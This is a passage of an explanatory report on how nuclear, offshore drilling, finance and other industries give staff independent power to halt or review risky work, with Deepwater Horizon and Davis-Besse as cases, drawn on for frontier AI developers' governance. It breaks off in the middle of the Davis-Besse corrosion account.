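# Independent safety authority in other industries and what AI developers can take from it

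## What is an independent safety authority, and what is it meant to prevent?

An independent safety authority is a person or body inside an organisation that can stop or block an activity on safety grounds and is not responsible for its cost or schedule. Nuclear operators, medicine manufacturers, banks, airlines and the US space agency NASA all have arrangements of this general kind, though the details differ widely. Some workplaces let any employee halt a task, while others require one named professional to sign before a product leaves the factory. Writers on AI governance have begun to consider these arrangements as possible models for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

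### The conflict of interest

Every organisation has line managers, who are responsible for producing its output on time and within budget. Usually they also decide whether the work is safe enough to continue. They know the work best, and people who study accidents disagree about whether a separate authority does better. But this arrangement gives one person two duties, which conflict when the safety judgement matters most.

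A hypothetical plant manager has promised to have a unit back in service on Monday. On Sunday, a technician reports a valve reading slightly outside its permitted range. Waiting for a new valve would cost the company $1 million. If the unit restarts with the old valve, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the valve fails and causes an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected harm from restarting is therefore $5 million, five times the cost of waiting, so the unit should stay shut down. But the manager has an incentive to restart it, because the delay is certain to hurt the manager's own budget, while an accident is unlikely and would mostly harm people outside the company. In 999 cases out of 1,000, a manager who restarts the unit will meet the deadline and seem to have been right.

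The reading is ambiguous (perhaps the gauge needs recalibrating), and even a careful person with a deadline has a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

Critics have described the same problem in finance. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) summarises a 2015 analysis by Arndorfer and Minto, who argued that staff who take risks on a company's behalf have historically had incentives to put profit ahead of lower risk when the two conflicted. They also argued that the staff who were supposed to check the risk-takers were often too close to them and came to share their appetite for risk. Giving the judgement to different staff therefore achieves little if both groups report to the same boss.

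Arndorfer and Minto also found that the checkers often lacked the expertise to challenge what they saw. Independence addresses bad motives but does not supply expertise. A reviewer who has nothing to gain from Monday's restart, but who shares the engineers' mistaken belief about the valve, will still approve the restart.

### Five powers

People use the word "authority" for powers of very different strength.

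- Advising means giving an opinion that the decision-maker is free to reject. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), offers comments for the chairman to consider and leaves the decision with the NRC.
- Halting means stopping work that is already under way, as when a worker sees a frayed sling and calls off a crane lift. Where every worker has this power, its usual name is stop-work authority.
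- Withholding concurrence means refusing an agreement that a decision needs before it can take effect. Nuclear construction has "hold points", steps beyond which work cannot proceed until a designated inspector consents.
- Certifying a release means signing a statement that a particular product meets the required standard. In the European Union a professional called a Qualified Person does this for each batch of medicine, and the batch stays in the warehouse until then.
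- Answering personally for the outcome means that a named individual has to account to the regulator for safety. Airlines have such an executive, the accountable manager, who also controls the money that safety requires.

The power to halt work and the power to withhold concurrence have opposite defaults. Work continues unless someone with the power to halt it speaks up, whereas work at a hold point stops until the inspector approves it. If safety staff are overworked, absent or timid, the first arrangement therefore favours production and the second favours caution. A company that gives its safety staff only a right to object puts the whole burden of stopping unsafe work on them.

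Personal answerability gives a senior manager something of their own to lose. Unlike the other arrangements, it blocks nothing by itself. The manager also remains in charge of cost and schedule, so strictly speaking they are not an independent safety authority. The arrangement still belongs in the comparison because it addresses the same conflict of interest, by changing the manager's motive.

### A written definition of independence

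Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations contains a short statement of what independence means in practice. The appendix dates from 1970 and sets quality-assurance requirements for the design, construction and operation of nuclear power plants. "Quality assurance" here means all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that a piece of equipment will work in service.

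Criterion I of the appendix, on organisation, requires the people who perform quality assurance to report to a level of management that gives them authority and organisational freedom, "including sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (text as it stood in August 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*). They must be free to identify problems, to start, recommend or provide solutions, and to verify that the solutions have been carried out. Those responsible for the programme at any site must have direct access to the managers they need. The company must set out everyone's authority and duties in writing. It may hire contractors to run the programme, but it remains responsible for it.

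The definition is narrow. A company may organise its quality staff in various ways as long as they have the required freedom, and the definition doesn't require an outside body. Independence from cost and schedule matters when these are "opposed to" safety, so a quality manager can still consider the budget at other times. The text doesn't define "sufficient", so the regulator and the company have to settle its meaning case by case.

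The powers listed in Criterion I are also fairly mild. They cover finding problems and following them up, but include no express power to stop work. Criterion X, on inspection, goes further by recognising the hold points described above, but Appendix B does not oblige a company to have any, only to mark them in the appropriate documents if the work requires them.

Other criteria in Appendix B require separation between individual colleagues. A design must be verified by someone other than the original designer, though that person can work for the same organisation. Inspectors may not inspect their own work, and auditors may not have direct responsibilities in the area they audit. Appendix B is a useful reference point because it applies these rules inside one company, on the view that a firm can contain real independence if it places people properly and gives them access to senior management.

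The NRC's July 2026 draft rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies use a new Appendix T instead of Appendix B when they repeat a design that someone has already built and operated. NRC staff told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that Appendix T supports every attribute of quality in Appendix B, and the committee judged it an adequate substitute for such plants. The first plant of any new design would still have to meet the 1970 criteria in Appendix B.

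### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide the work of controlling risk according to a more general scheme, the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, maintains the model and issued the current version in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the three lines. Operating managers are the first line, and they are responsible for the risks and run the daily controls. Risk specialists are the second line, and they guide, monitor and challenge the managers. Internal auditors are the third line, and they examine how well these arrangements work and report to the board.

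The scheme is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% reported that their organisation followed it. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone, and some of it is limited. One survey, which covered only 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and measured perceptions, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Schuett treats the scheme's popularity as weak evidence in its favour, since companies may have copied one another, and its failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it.

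The model does not itself give anyone a veto, so a company could staff all three lines generously and still have nobody who can stop a launch. The risk specialists support and challenge the operating managers, who still make the decisions. In the 2026 version, as Mims describes it, the auditors give assurance and advice but do not take on decision-making authority.

If a company does give someone the power to block a launch, that person belongs in the second line rather than in internal audit. Blocking a launch is a management decision, and *New lines*, from the Chartered IIA (the institute's affiliate for the UK and Ireland), holds that nobody can be independent of management while also taking on management responsibilities. An auditor with a veto would later have to audit their own use of it. A milder form of this concern arose over the 2026 version of the Three Lines Model, whose draft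 described cases in which internal audit might take over some second-line duties. *IIA Three Lines Model Society Comment Letter* (2026) warned that auditors might end up reviewing themselves, and the published statement requires safeguards in such cases.

"Independent" therefore has two meanings. Auditors are entirely independent of management, and as a result they decide nothing. A safety authority makes decisions within management but has no responsibility for cost or schedule, which is what Appendix B means by independence. This second kind is the one that matters for a power to block, and it is harder to protect because the holder works every day with people who want approval.

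A company's risk department can do its job well without being a safety authority, because the risks it watches may be to the company rather than to society. Schuett observed in 2022 that risk teams at large technology companies mostly dealt with business risks, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation, and that harm to society was usually not a major concern.

### Eight questions to ask of any such power

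Job titles are a poor guide to how much a safety authority can do. Two companies may each have a "head of safety", but one can stop production while the other can only give advice. The answers to eight questions show how much authority each one has.

1. What triggers the power? A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a worker's belief that something is dangerous, but it misses any hazard that nobody thought to write down.
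2. What can the holder block? It may be a single task, one batch of a product, or a whole programme.
3. Who can override it? An override is a superior's decision to proceed against the safety authority's objection. Most holders have a superior somewhere, so much depends on how high the objection must travel and whether the person who overrules it has to leave a written record.
4. Who decides on restart? If the line manager can declare the problem solved the same afternoon, the power to halt buys a few hours. Restart authority, the power to decide that halted work may resume, can matter more than the halt.
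5. Who appoints and removes the holder? Removal protection is a rule that makes it hard to dismiss, demote or replace the holder. Without it, a manager who cannot overrule an objection may still be able to replace the objector.
6. Who sets the holder's pay and budget? A bonus for meeting launch dates brings the conflict of interest straight back. A budget too small to pay for tests leaves the holder with opinions and no data.
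7. What information does the holder see? Schuett passes on a warning from research by Zhivitskaya (2015): the people who oversee risk-takers may not realise that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them.
8. What law stands behind the power? A company can repeal its own rules when they become inconvenient. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In those four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and official inspectors and third parties check compliance. AI risk management relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

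Appendix B does well on some of these points but does not address others. It has the force of federal regulation. The trigger is broad, since companies must promptly identify and correct any condition adverse to quality. They must also keep retrievable records of inspections, tests and audits. But Appendix B does not specify who appoints or dismisses the head of quality assurance, how that person is paid, what procedure a superior must follow to overrule an objection, or who may let work resume after a stoppage. A company could pay its quality manager a bonus for finishing on time without breaking any express term of Criterion I, unless the regulator decided that the manager's independence was no longer "sufficient".

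### What an AI developer decides

At a frontier AI developer, three decisions could call for a power of this kind.

One decision is whether to start or continue a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. The developer can test the model at intervals during the run, so the decision to continue comes up repeatedly. Stopping leaves very expensive computers idle, but engineers can usually resume later from a saved copy of the model.

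Another decision is whether to deploy a model internally, letting the company's own staff use it before any public release or without one. Staff may have it write software or run experiments, with access to the company's systems. This decision is easy to overlook because it needs no launch date or customer, and employees may gradually come to rely on a model without anyone formally deciding that they should.

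Public release is the most visible of the three and the most exposed to competition. A developer can withdraw a model that it offers through its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot get them back.

AI developers have different rules on who may make these decisions. When Schuett sketched how a medium-sized AI laboratory might apply the three lines model, he gave the lowest level of responsibility for managing risk to research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects. This creates the familiar conflict, because the people who understand the AI model best are also the ones who most want the training run to finish.

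## Can any worker stop dangerous work, and do workers use the power?

Stop-work authority, the power of every worker to halt a dangerous task, is easy to grant. It goes to the people nearest the hazard, who may notice a problem well before a manager does, but they may not use it. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that workers stop readily when another crew can take over the job, and much less readily when stopping means that an urgent job doesn't get done. The power also doesn't help when nobody on the site has recognised the danger, which is roughly what happened on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010.

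### The US offshore rule of 2013

The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven people in the Gulf of Mexico. Three years later the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the US offshore safety regulator, ordered every company operating oil and gas facilities on the country's outer continental shelf to adopt a stop-work programme. The Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal, contains the rule, the objections BSEE received and its replies. The main provisions are sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

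Suppose a worker smells gas while a colleague is getting ready to weld. Under the rule, the worker may stop the job or decline to take part in it. This applies even if the worker is junior or works for a contractor, because the company must give this authority to "all personnel", which BSEE defines to include contracted workers.

The power applies when there is "imminent risk or danger", defined as any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant harm to the environment. Gas near a welding torch clearly qualifies. The definition sets no time limit, so as worded it may also cover a slower hazard, such as a corroded support that could fail next month. A worker who knows only the everyday meaning of "imminent" might not realise this.

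Anyone who receives the instruction to stop must comply immediately. A welder, for example, can't finish the weld first and argue later. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly way, because leaving some tasks half done creates a new danger.

The person with "ultimate work authority" decides when work can restart. The company can give this authority, which covers final decisions about activities and operations on the facility, to only one person at a time, even when a drilling rig and a platform are working side by side. Everyone on board must know who that person is. Work may resume once that person determines that the danger is absent or has passed, and the decision must then be recorded in writing as soon as practicable.

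BSEE rejected two proposals to narrow these powers. Several commenters pointed out that most offshore operations involve some danger, and asked BSEE to let workers stop work only for risks that were "significant" as well as imminent. BSEE answered that significance is difficult to quantify. Another commenter wanted the task's immediate supervisor to decide on restarting work. BSEE kept that decision with the holder of ultimate work authority, reasoning that this person is responsible for safety and operations across the whole facility.

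That reply shows that the rule takes the restart decision away from the supervisor whose job is running late but leaves it with line management. Everyone on the facility can halt work, and one manager, whom the company has picked and who is also responsible for operations, can restart it.

The company must teach new arrivals how to stop work, go over the procedure at safety meetings and keep records of both. One commenter on the proposed rules also asked for an independent, anonymous survey at least every three years to find out whether practices such as stopping work had become established. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future guidance or rules. A company could therefore have complete training records without knowing whether its workers would stop a job.

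### Fear of reprisal and fear of blame

Some commenters thought stop-work programmes should stay voluntary. The Federal Register entry also records the objection that existing programmes had failed in past offshore accidents because workers hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. BSEE replied that a mandatory programme was necessary to promote safety and to make all personnel aware of their responsibility. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a worker can know about the power and still expect to lose the next contract for using it.

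The rule does require companies to grant the authority "without fear of reprisal". But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, argued in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) that BSEE's rules didn't do enough to protect workers from retaliation. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2010 would have protected offshore workers who reported safety violations, but Congress let it lapse. Some environmental statutes might give offshore workers limited protection. US miners have stronger protection, since the law forbids employers to fire them for making a safety complaint and lets them seek legal relief if they are fired.

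Workers felt this fear in at least two accidents. After a fire at the Tosco Avon oil refinery in California in February 1999, workers told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they had felt pressure not to stop work because of cost and production demands. In November 2012, an explosion killed several people on a Gulf of Mexico platform owned by Black Elk Energy. All 24 crew members on board worked for contractors, and BSEE's investigators noted that they had not stopped work for fear of losing their jobs. Both accidents happened before the 2013 rule took effect, so they are evidence of the problem BSEE had to solve, not of how well its solution worked.

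The rule gives workers "the responsibility and authority" to stop work, and the word "responsibility" makes this right close to a duty. After an accident, the company could therefore also blame workers who were nearby for not stopping the work. The Chemical Safety Board described the dilemma for workers, who risk criticism if they stop work and blame if they don't. It warned that some might respond by trying not to notice hazards. British offshore regulations avoid this problem for workers' safety representatives by stating that their powers impose no duty on them.

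### Norway's right to halt

Norway gives a stronger power to a smaller group, the safety representatives whom workers elect. Under the Working Environment Act (*Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, published in English by the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority), a representative may halt work if they find that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else will avert it. The stoppage may go no further than the representative considers necessary, and the representative must report it and the reason to the employer without delay. Work stays halted until the inspectorate decides whether it may continue. The representative is not liable for any loss the stoppage causes the company.

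Norway's oil and gas industry has an extra step. Under *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, a regulation from Havtil, the country's petroleum safety regulator, the safety representative demands that the person responsible for an operation halt it. That person can propose another way of dealing with the danger, but if the representative doesn't accept the proposal, the work must stop immediately.

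The Chemical Safety Board compared the American rule with those of Norway and two other offshore producers.

| Country | Who can halt work | Trigger | Who decides on restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2013 rule) | Anyone on the facility | Danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The company's holder of ultimate work authority |
| Norway | An elected safety representative | Immediate danger to employees that nothing else will avert | The inspectorate |
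| United Kingdom | The regulator, after safety representatives report a risk through the installation manager | Imminent risk, in the view of at least two representatives | The regulator |
| Australia | The supervisor, or a safety representative if no supervisor can be found | Imminent danger | The regulator, if the representative and supervisor disagree |

American workers have the widest power to stop work but the weakest say over whether it restarts. The holder of ultimate work authority can order a restart ten minutes later, and the rule gives the worker no way to keep the job halted while someone else looks at it. Workers can report unsafe conditions to BSEE anonymously, but a report doesn't hold up the work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board feared that managers might order a restart to save money, or that distant managers might order one without understanding the job. The second fear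 is less persuasive because BSEE required the holder to be on the facility, although a call from head office can still influence someone on board. The board wanted BSEE to step in whenever workers and managers disagreed about a restart, and expected most disputes to end before an inspector arrived.

A rig may stand idle while the inspectorate decides whether work can restart, which is probably one reason Norway limits this power to elected representatives and cases of immediate danger. A law that let every worker shut down a rig until an inspector came would be hard to sustain. Unlike the American rule, the Norwegian one doesn't cover harm to the environment.

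Elected representatives also spare workers from having to confront the boss alone. In Britain, an offshore worker can take a concern to a representative, who raises it with the installation manager. Norway and Australia have similar arrangements, and all three countries include contractors' workers. BSEE's rules don't provide for elected representatives. They require companies to consult their own employees but not contractors' workers, who are most of the people aboard offshore facilities.

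This comparison covers only legal rights, which can go unused in Norway as well as in the Gulf of Mexico. It doesn't measure how often representatives halt work or how many accidents they prevent.

### The crew of the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon was finishing work at BP's Macondo well. Transocean owned the rig and operated it under contract, and 118 of the 126 people on board worked for contractors. According to the Chemical Safety Board, both BP and Transocean already had stop-work programmes of the type that BSEE later made compulsory, though without adequate protection for workers. The crew therefore had the power to stop work, at least under company policy.

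Nobody used this power in time. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes a crew that didn't understand the danger until very late. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal off the oil and gas in the rock. That afternoon, BP's well site leaders and Transocean staff carried out a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. The result clearly showed a leak, but the well site leaders misread it, apparently in part because experienced Transocean crew members had suggested an explanation that the report calls implausible on its face.

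More warnings came in the last hour, including abnormal drill-pipe pressure from 9:01 p.m., but the people monitoring the well missed them. When they recognised the blowout, they activated the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed designed to close off the well. By then oil and gas had passed it and were rushing up towards the rig.

The commission's lawyers traced these mistakes to management. Transocean had not adequately trained its employees to detect oil or gas entering a well, and had not told them the lessons of a similar near miss. BP had kept changing its plans until the last minute, which confused people on the rig. The people in charge of the test believed that the well was sound, which is enough to explain why work went on. Someone may still have had doubts about the test and kept quiet out of fear.

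A stronger right to stop work would probably have made little difference that evening. An elected representative who accepted the same explanation of the test would have had no reason to halt the work. The Chemical Safety Board has also argued that workers should be able to stop when a critical barrier is lost, even if the danger isn't imminent. This is sensible for a well with several layers of protection, since losing one may cause no immediate harm, but the crew at Macondo didn't know they had lost the barrier.

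A hold point might have worked better if it had required somebody outside the crew to compare the test result with a written standard. The crew on the rig could not then have run the test, explained away its result and moved on to the next step on their own, however plausible their explanation. The outside reviewer could still have made the same mistake.

### How often workers stop

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often people stop work, because there is usually nothing to investigate when a stoppage prevents an accident. Two studies examined everyday work more directly.

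In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) describe ten focus groups about what helps people stop an unsafe task and what gets in the way. The participants worked in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The decision to stop depended on individual willingness, but also on procedures, technical conditions and how other people were likely to react. Some workers feared those reactions or worried about their job security. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier.

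The groups also found some value in formal policies, because a worker could cite the policy as the reason for stopping. This complicates the Chemical Safety Board's complaint about responsibility. A worker can more easily tell an impatient supervisor "I'm required to stop" than "I've decided to stop", even if the requirement exposes the worker to blame later. It may be best to require the company to accept the stoppage and to free the worker from liability for missing a hazard.

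What workers say in focus groups about stopping work may differ from what they do. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed workers on the job. One of the researchers spent three months inside a water utility, and the paper relies mainly on his time with six maintenance crews, a total of ten operators, who repaired burst mains, leaks and broken valves. He rode in their trucks, took notes on each job and questioned them between jobs. Interviews with supervisors, managers and safety advisers provided background.

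The crews often stopped work, giving up at least one job on more than half of the days observed. Operators working alone handed all or part of almost half of their jobs to another crew. Crews with an excavator did so less often, but still more than once a week on average. New operators swapped stories about which jobs to hand over and regarded this as part of learning the trade.

Havinga and colleagues' numbers include any case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the time originally planned and with its usual members and equipment. They cover repairs put off so that a neighbourhood would have water at dinner time, and jobs that needed a bigger crew, different tools or more hours than remained in the shift. Many of these choices also made the work safer, but the operators thought of them as finding the best way to get the job done rather than as safety decisions. So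 the study shows that stopping can be routine when it's part of planning, not that workers frequently invoke a right to stop dangerous work.

Formal instructions had much less effect. Before hazardous tasks, the crews filled in checklists, and they were supposed to cancel the job if they couldn't meet every requirement. All but one of the crews said some item was impossible to satisfy. They ticked it, crossed it or left it blank, and carried on. They reasoned that the next crew would have the same tools and face the same conditions, so cancelling would delay the repair without making it safer.

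A checklist requirement stopped a job in only one case, and in that case waiting was useful. An operator found that the repair was inside a railway corridor, where the rules required a rail observer, so he called his supervisor and the dispatch office to ask for one. He hadn't opened the checklist, but he knew that it required an observer and that the company could send one.

Colleagues' reactions also helped. Operators said that people took them seriously if they stopped because something felt unsafe or because they were tired. They rarely had to justify themselves. The dispatchers, who assigned the jobs, didn't expect the first crew to finish every one, partly because the public's descriptions of leaks were vague. A crew that handed a job back gave the dispatcher useful information about what the next crew should bring.

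Even these crews kept going if a job was urgent and no other crew was free. They were also reluctant to leave a half-dug hole, which would endanger the public and make more work for the next crew. An AI training run is easier to interrupt in this respect. Crews at the most remote depot, who often heard what had become of the jobs they gave up, talked most about the extra burden on colleagues.

This was one department of one utility, and a leaking pipe is very different from a deepwater well. An oil company doesn't have a second rig standing by. These differences make the finding more worrying for offshore drilling, where the conditions that made stopping easy at the utility are mostly missing.

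### Policies that rely on courage

Many companies treat a failure to stop work as a lack of courage, and respond with posters, pledges and training in how to speak up. Havinga and colleagues explain that companies often ask workers to sign a promise to stop if they see something unsafe, and that the signature can later help to hold them accountable for an accident. Abdelhamid and Everett argued in 2000 that a root cause of construction accidents is workers carrying on after they notice an unsafe condition. That may be true of some accidents, but it does little to explain why the workers carried on.

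Assertiveness training has a mixed record. Early courses for airline crews strongly emphasised challenging a superior, and some made people more willing to do so in training exercises. But the reviews that Havinga and colleagues cite did not find that the wider programmes containing these courses improved safety, in aviation or elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the training is useless, since serious accidents are rare and a real improvement could be hard to detect, but it does make the training a weak basis for a company's final safeguard.

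Stopping dangerous work can also look like a mistake in hindsight. If a task has a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal accident, a worker should stop it. But if 100 workers each stopped such a task, about 99 of them would have interrupted a job that was going to end safely. Their supervisors would see the delays but not the accident they prevented. A company that rewards only the workers whose alarms prove correct will teach the others to keep quiet. Some safety researchers therefore think it is essential to support workers who stop in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

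A different approach, based on the water utility case, is to make stopping work require less courage. Havinga and colleagues recommend involving workers in planning, so that proposing a change to a job is ordinary. They also suggest teaching new workers when to hand a job over and setting up specialised teams for difficult cases. Procedures should include an alternative for any requirement that crews sometimes can't meet.

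These measures cost money. Spare crews spend some of their time waiting, and a schedule with room for delays looks inefficient. Where a second crew is impossible, a company could keep an engineer on call to review ambiguous tests, or agree in advance on a slower method that the crew can switch to without asking permission. None of the studies here tested them on a drilling rig, but the measures fit the pattern at the utility, where crews stopped work when they could see how it would eventually get done.

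Planning can make confrontations over stoppages rarer, but some will always happen because the job is urgent, the delay is expensive and there is no alternative to offer. Legal protection matters most in these cases. A rig worker who has a bad feeling about the well but is under pressure to keep to the schedule will find it easier to stop if the employer can't dismiss or sue anyone for stopping, and if someone other than the manager who lost the time decides when to restart.

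## What do safety review committees at nuclear plants decide?

Safety review committees at nuclear plants decide very little. They are standing groups that examine proposed changes and events at a plant, and in both the United States and Britain they mainly advise managers, who can reject the advice. At the American plant described below, a committee that disagreed with the plant manager had to tell a vice president of the same company. In Britain, an operator that plans to reject its committee's advice must tell the government regulator and explain why.

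### Three layers of review

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981), a guide for the agency's staff on judging licence applications, describes three groups that check the work of a plant's operators.

An onsite committee, whose members work at the plant, reviews proposed tests and changes to equipment or procedures. It also looks into unplanned events that matter for safety. An offsite committee reviews much of the same material. It must be independent of the people who operate the plant, although its members may belong to the same company.

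After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC added another layer, the independent safety engineering group. The group needed at least five engineers who worked on nothing else. They were based at the plant but had to report to a senior technical official elsewhere in the company who was outside the management chain for power production. A company with several plants could do some of this work centrally and keep a slightly smaller group at each site.

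This arrangement gave the engineers time for safety reviews, because they didn't have to fit them around another job, and a boss who wasn't responsible for delivering electricity. Committee members often lack both. The arrangement comes close to the independence from cost and schedule that Appendix B requires for quality-assurance staff.

The engineers watched maintenance and operations to check that people did them correctly. They also studied reports from other plants for lessons they could apply to their own, and at least once a month they sent management a summary of their work with advice on safety. The criteria gave them no power to stop anything. They needed only an engineering degree and two to four years of experience, including one or two in nuclear work, so a fairly junior engineer might have to challenge a manager who had run reactors for decades.

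### The two boards at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had both kinds of committee. The rules for both were in the plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating requirements attached to its licence. A company can't change these requirements without the NRC's agreement.

The NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1988) gives the rules for the onsite committee, the Station Review Board. Its eight members were managers and supervisors from operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry and radiation protection, technical support and quality assurance. The plant manager chose one of them as chairman. The board met at least once a month, and a quorum was the chairman and four other members, or their alternates.

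These people knew the plant well, but some of them were the plant manager's own assistants. The quality assurance manager had the clearest duty to put safety ahead of the schedule, yet the board could meet without that manager. The overlap was greater at Shoreham, a plant in New York State. According to its *Administrative Controls* (1990), the operations manager chaired the onsite committee, and the plant manager, whom the committee was supposed to advise, was an alternate chairman.

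Davis-Besse's offsite committee, the Company Nuclear Review Board, was further removed from the plant's daily operation. The NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1980) lists ten positions, including two vice presidents, the director of quality assurance and the heads of the company's fossil-fuel plants and transmission network. The head of Davis-Besse was also a member, but people with line responsibility for operating the plant could make up only a minority of the quorum. The board could consult outside experts but didn't have to include any as members. Most of its members were therefore independent of the reactor's daily operation, but they still shared the company's interest in selling electricity.

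After the plant's first year, this board had to meet only once every six months. That might be enough to spot a trend in the plant's performance, but it is far too slow for deciding whether to keep running next week. The board advised the company's president in 1980, but by 1988 it advised the vice president in charge of nuclear power, who was closer to the running of the reactor.

### Replacing a valve

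Suppose that in 1988 engineers at Davis-Besse want to replace a valve on one of the main steam lines. The technical specifications require this valve to close within five seconds when the plant needs to seal the containment, the building around the reactor. The new valve closes just as fast but has a different control circuit.

Someone other than the designer must review the design, but the reviewer can be a colleague from the same department. The reviewer decides whether a specialist, such as an electrical engineer, should also look at it, and whether the new valve raises an "unreviewed safety question", roughly a danger that the plant's approved safety analysis doesn't cover. Under the federal rules of the time, a company could make a change without asking the NRC only if the change raised no such question and didn't alter the technical specifications.

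If the answer is no, the plant manager can approve the installation. The onsite and offsite boards must both check the written safety evaluation, but the wording allows them to do this after the valve is in place.

Now suppose the new valve takes seven seconds to close. The company would need to change the five-second limit, which is part of its licence. The onsite board must therefore review the proposal and recommend in writing that the plant manager approve or reject it. The offsite board reviews it too, and the NRC makes the final decision.

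If the plant manager disagrees with the onsite board, the board must notify the vice president and the offsite board in writing within 24 hours. The notice doesn't suspend the manager's decision, and the manager remains responsible for resolving the disagreement. The vice president may step in, but the procedure doesn't require it.

The board can't delay proposed work. Its best means of resistance is its written finding on whether a proposal raises an unreviewed safety question. If a manager went ahead despite a yes, NRC inspectors would have a record that the plant's own experts thought the company needed permission. This is probably a strong deterrent, but it works because the regulator has power over the licence.

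In 1980 the onsite board reviewed every proposed change to equipment that affected nuclear safety, and most plant procedures. The later rules reduced what it reviewed, which spared managers a great deal of paperwork and may have left them more time for difficult cases. They also meant that one colleague of the designer might be the only person to review an ordinary change before the plant manager approved it.

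Davis-Besse's licence required the operators to shut the reactor down and telephone the NRC within an hour if the plant violated a safety limit, a fixed bound on a quantity such as pressure. Neither board had to invoke this rule. The onsite board's role was to review the report afterwards.

### Condition 13 of the British licence

Licence condition 13 of the standard British nuclear site licence requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee. The *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, reproduces the condition and explains how inspectors should judge whether an operator meets it.

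The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator. Five members, again including an independent one, must attend each meeting. Under ONR's definition, the operator's employees, directors, contractors and consultants don't count as independent, and an independent member may receive nothing from the operator except a fee for serving on the committee. ONR can have any member removed by telling the operator that it doesn't agree to the appointment. It also approves the committee's terms of reference, which the operator can't alter on its own.

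Under paragraph 10 of the condition, an operator that intends to reject any of the committee's advice, even in part, must notify ONR "as soon as practicable" and give its reasons. The duty arises when the operator forms the intention, so ONR should often hear before the operator acts. Paragraph 10 doesn't make the operator wait for a reply, but an executive who wants to overrule the committee must be willing to defend the decision to the site's regulator.

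ONR doesn't want the committee to have a veto. Its inspectors check that the terms of reference don't require the committee to "agree, endorse or approve" anything, because that could undermine its advisory role. The committee may still advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that management reject it. One likely benefit is that executives can't use the committee's approval to avoid responsibility for a decision, and the committee doesn't have to defend its own earlier approvals when something goes wrong.

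One possible way around the duty to notify is to avoid calling a warning "advice". ONR uses that word only where ignoring a point could significantly affect nuclear safety or breach the licence. The operator can reject lesser points without notifying anyone, so there is some incentive to record a concern as a mere comment. But ONR must receive a full record of each meeting within 14 days, which gives its inspectors a chance to notice.

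The other is to claim there is no time for a meeting. Operators may arrange to consult members about urgent proposals without convening the whole committee. ONR must approve these arrangements in advance, and its guide limits them to genuine safety problems, so commercial convenience is not enough. The operator must also bring the matter to a proper meeting as soon as possible.

### The corrosion that reviewers missed

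In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the reactor's head, the steel lid of the vessel that contains the nuclear fuel. Cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles in the head, and its boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. The US Congress's audit office called it the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004). By 2002, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) operated the plant.

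People at the plant had seen warning signs for years. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that they found boric acid on the head during the 1998 refuelling shutdown but blamed a leaking flange. By June 1999, filters in the radiation monitors, normally changed once a month, were clogging far more often. An NRC overview, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, adds that the filters contained corrosion particles as well as boric acid, and that acid had built up on the air coolers inside the containment. In 2000, an NRC inspector based at the plant was shown evidence of rust and boric acid on the head.

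The two boards had a remit broad enough to investigate. Davis-Besse's *Administrative Controls* (1998) made the onsite board responsible for reviewing reports of "abnormal degradation of systems designed to contain radioactive material", a description that fits a corroding reactor head well. That board also had to review potential safety hazards discovered during operation, and the offsite board could ask it to investigate a particular subject.

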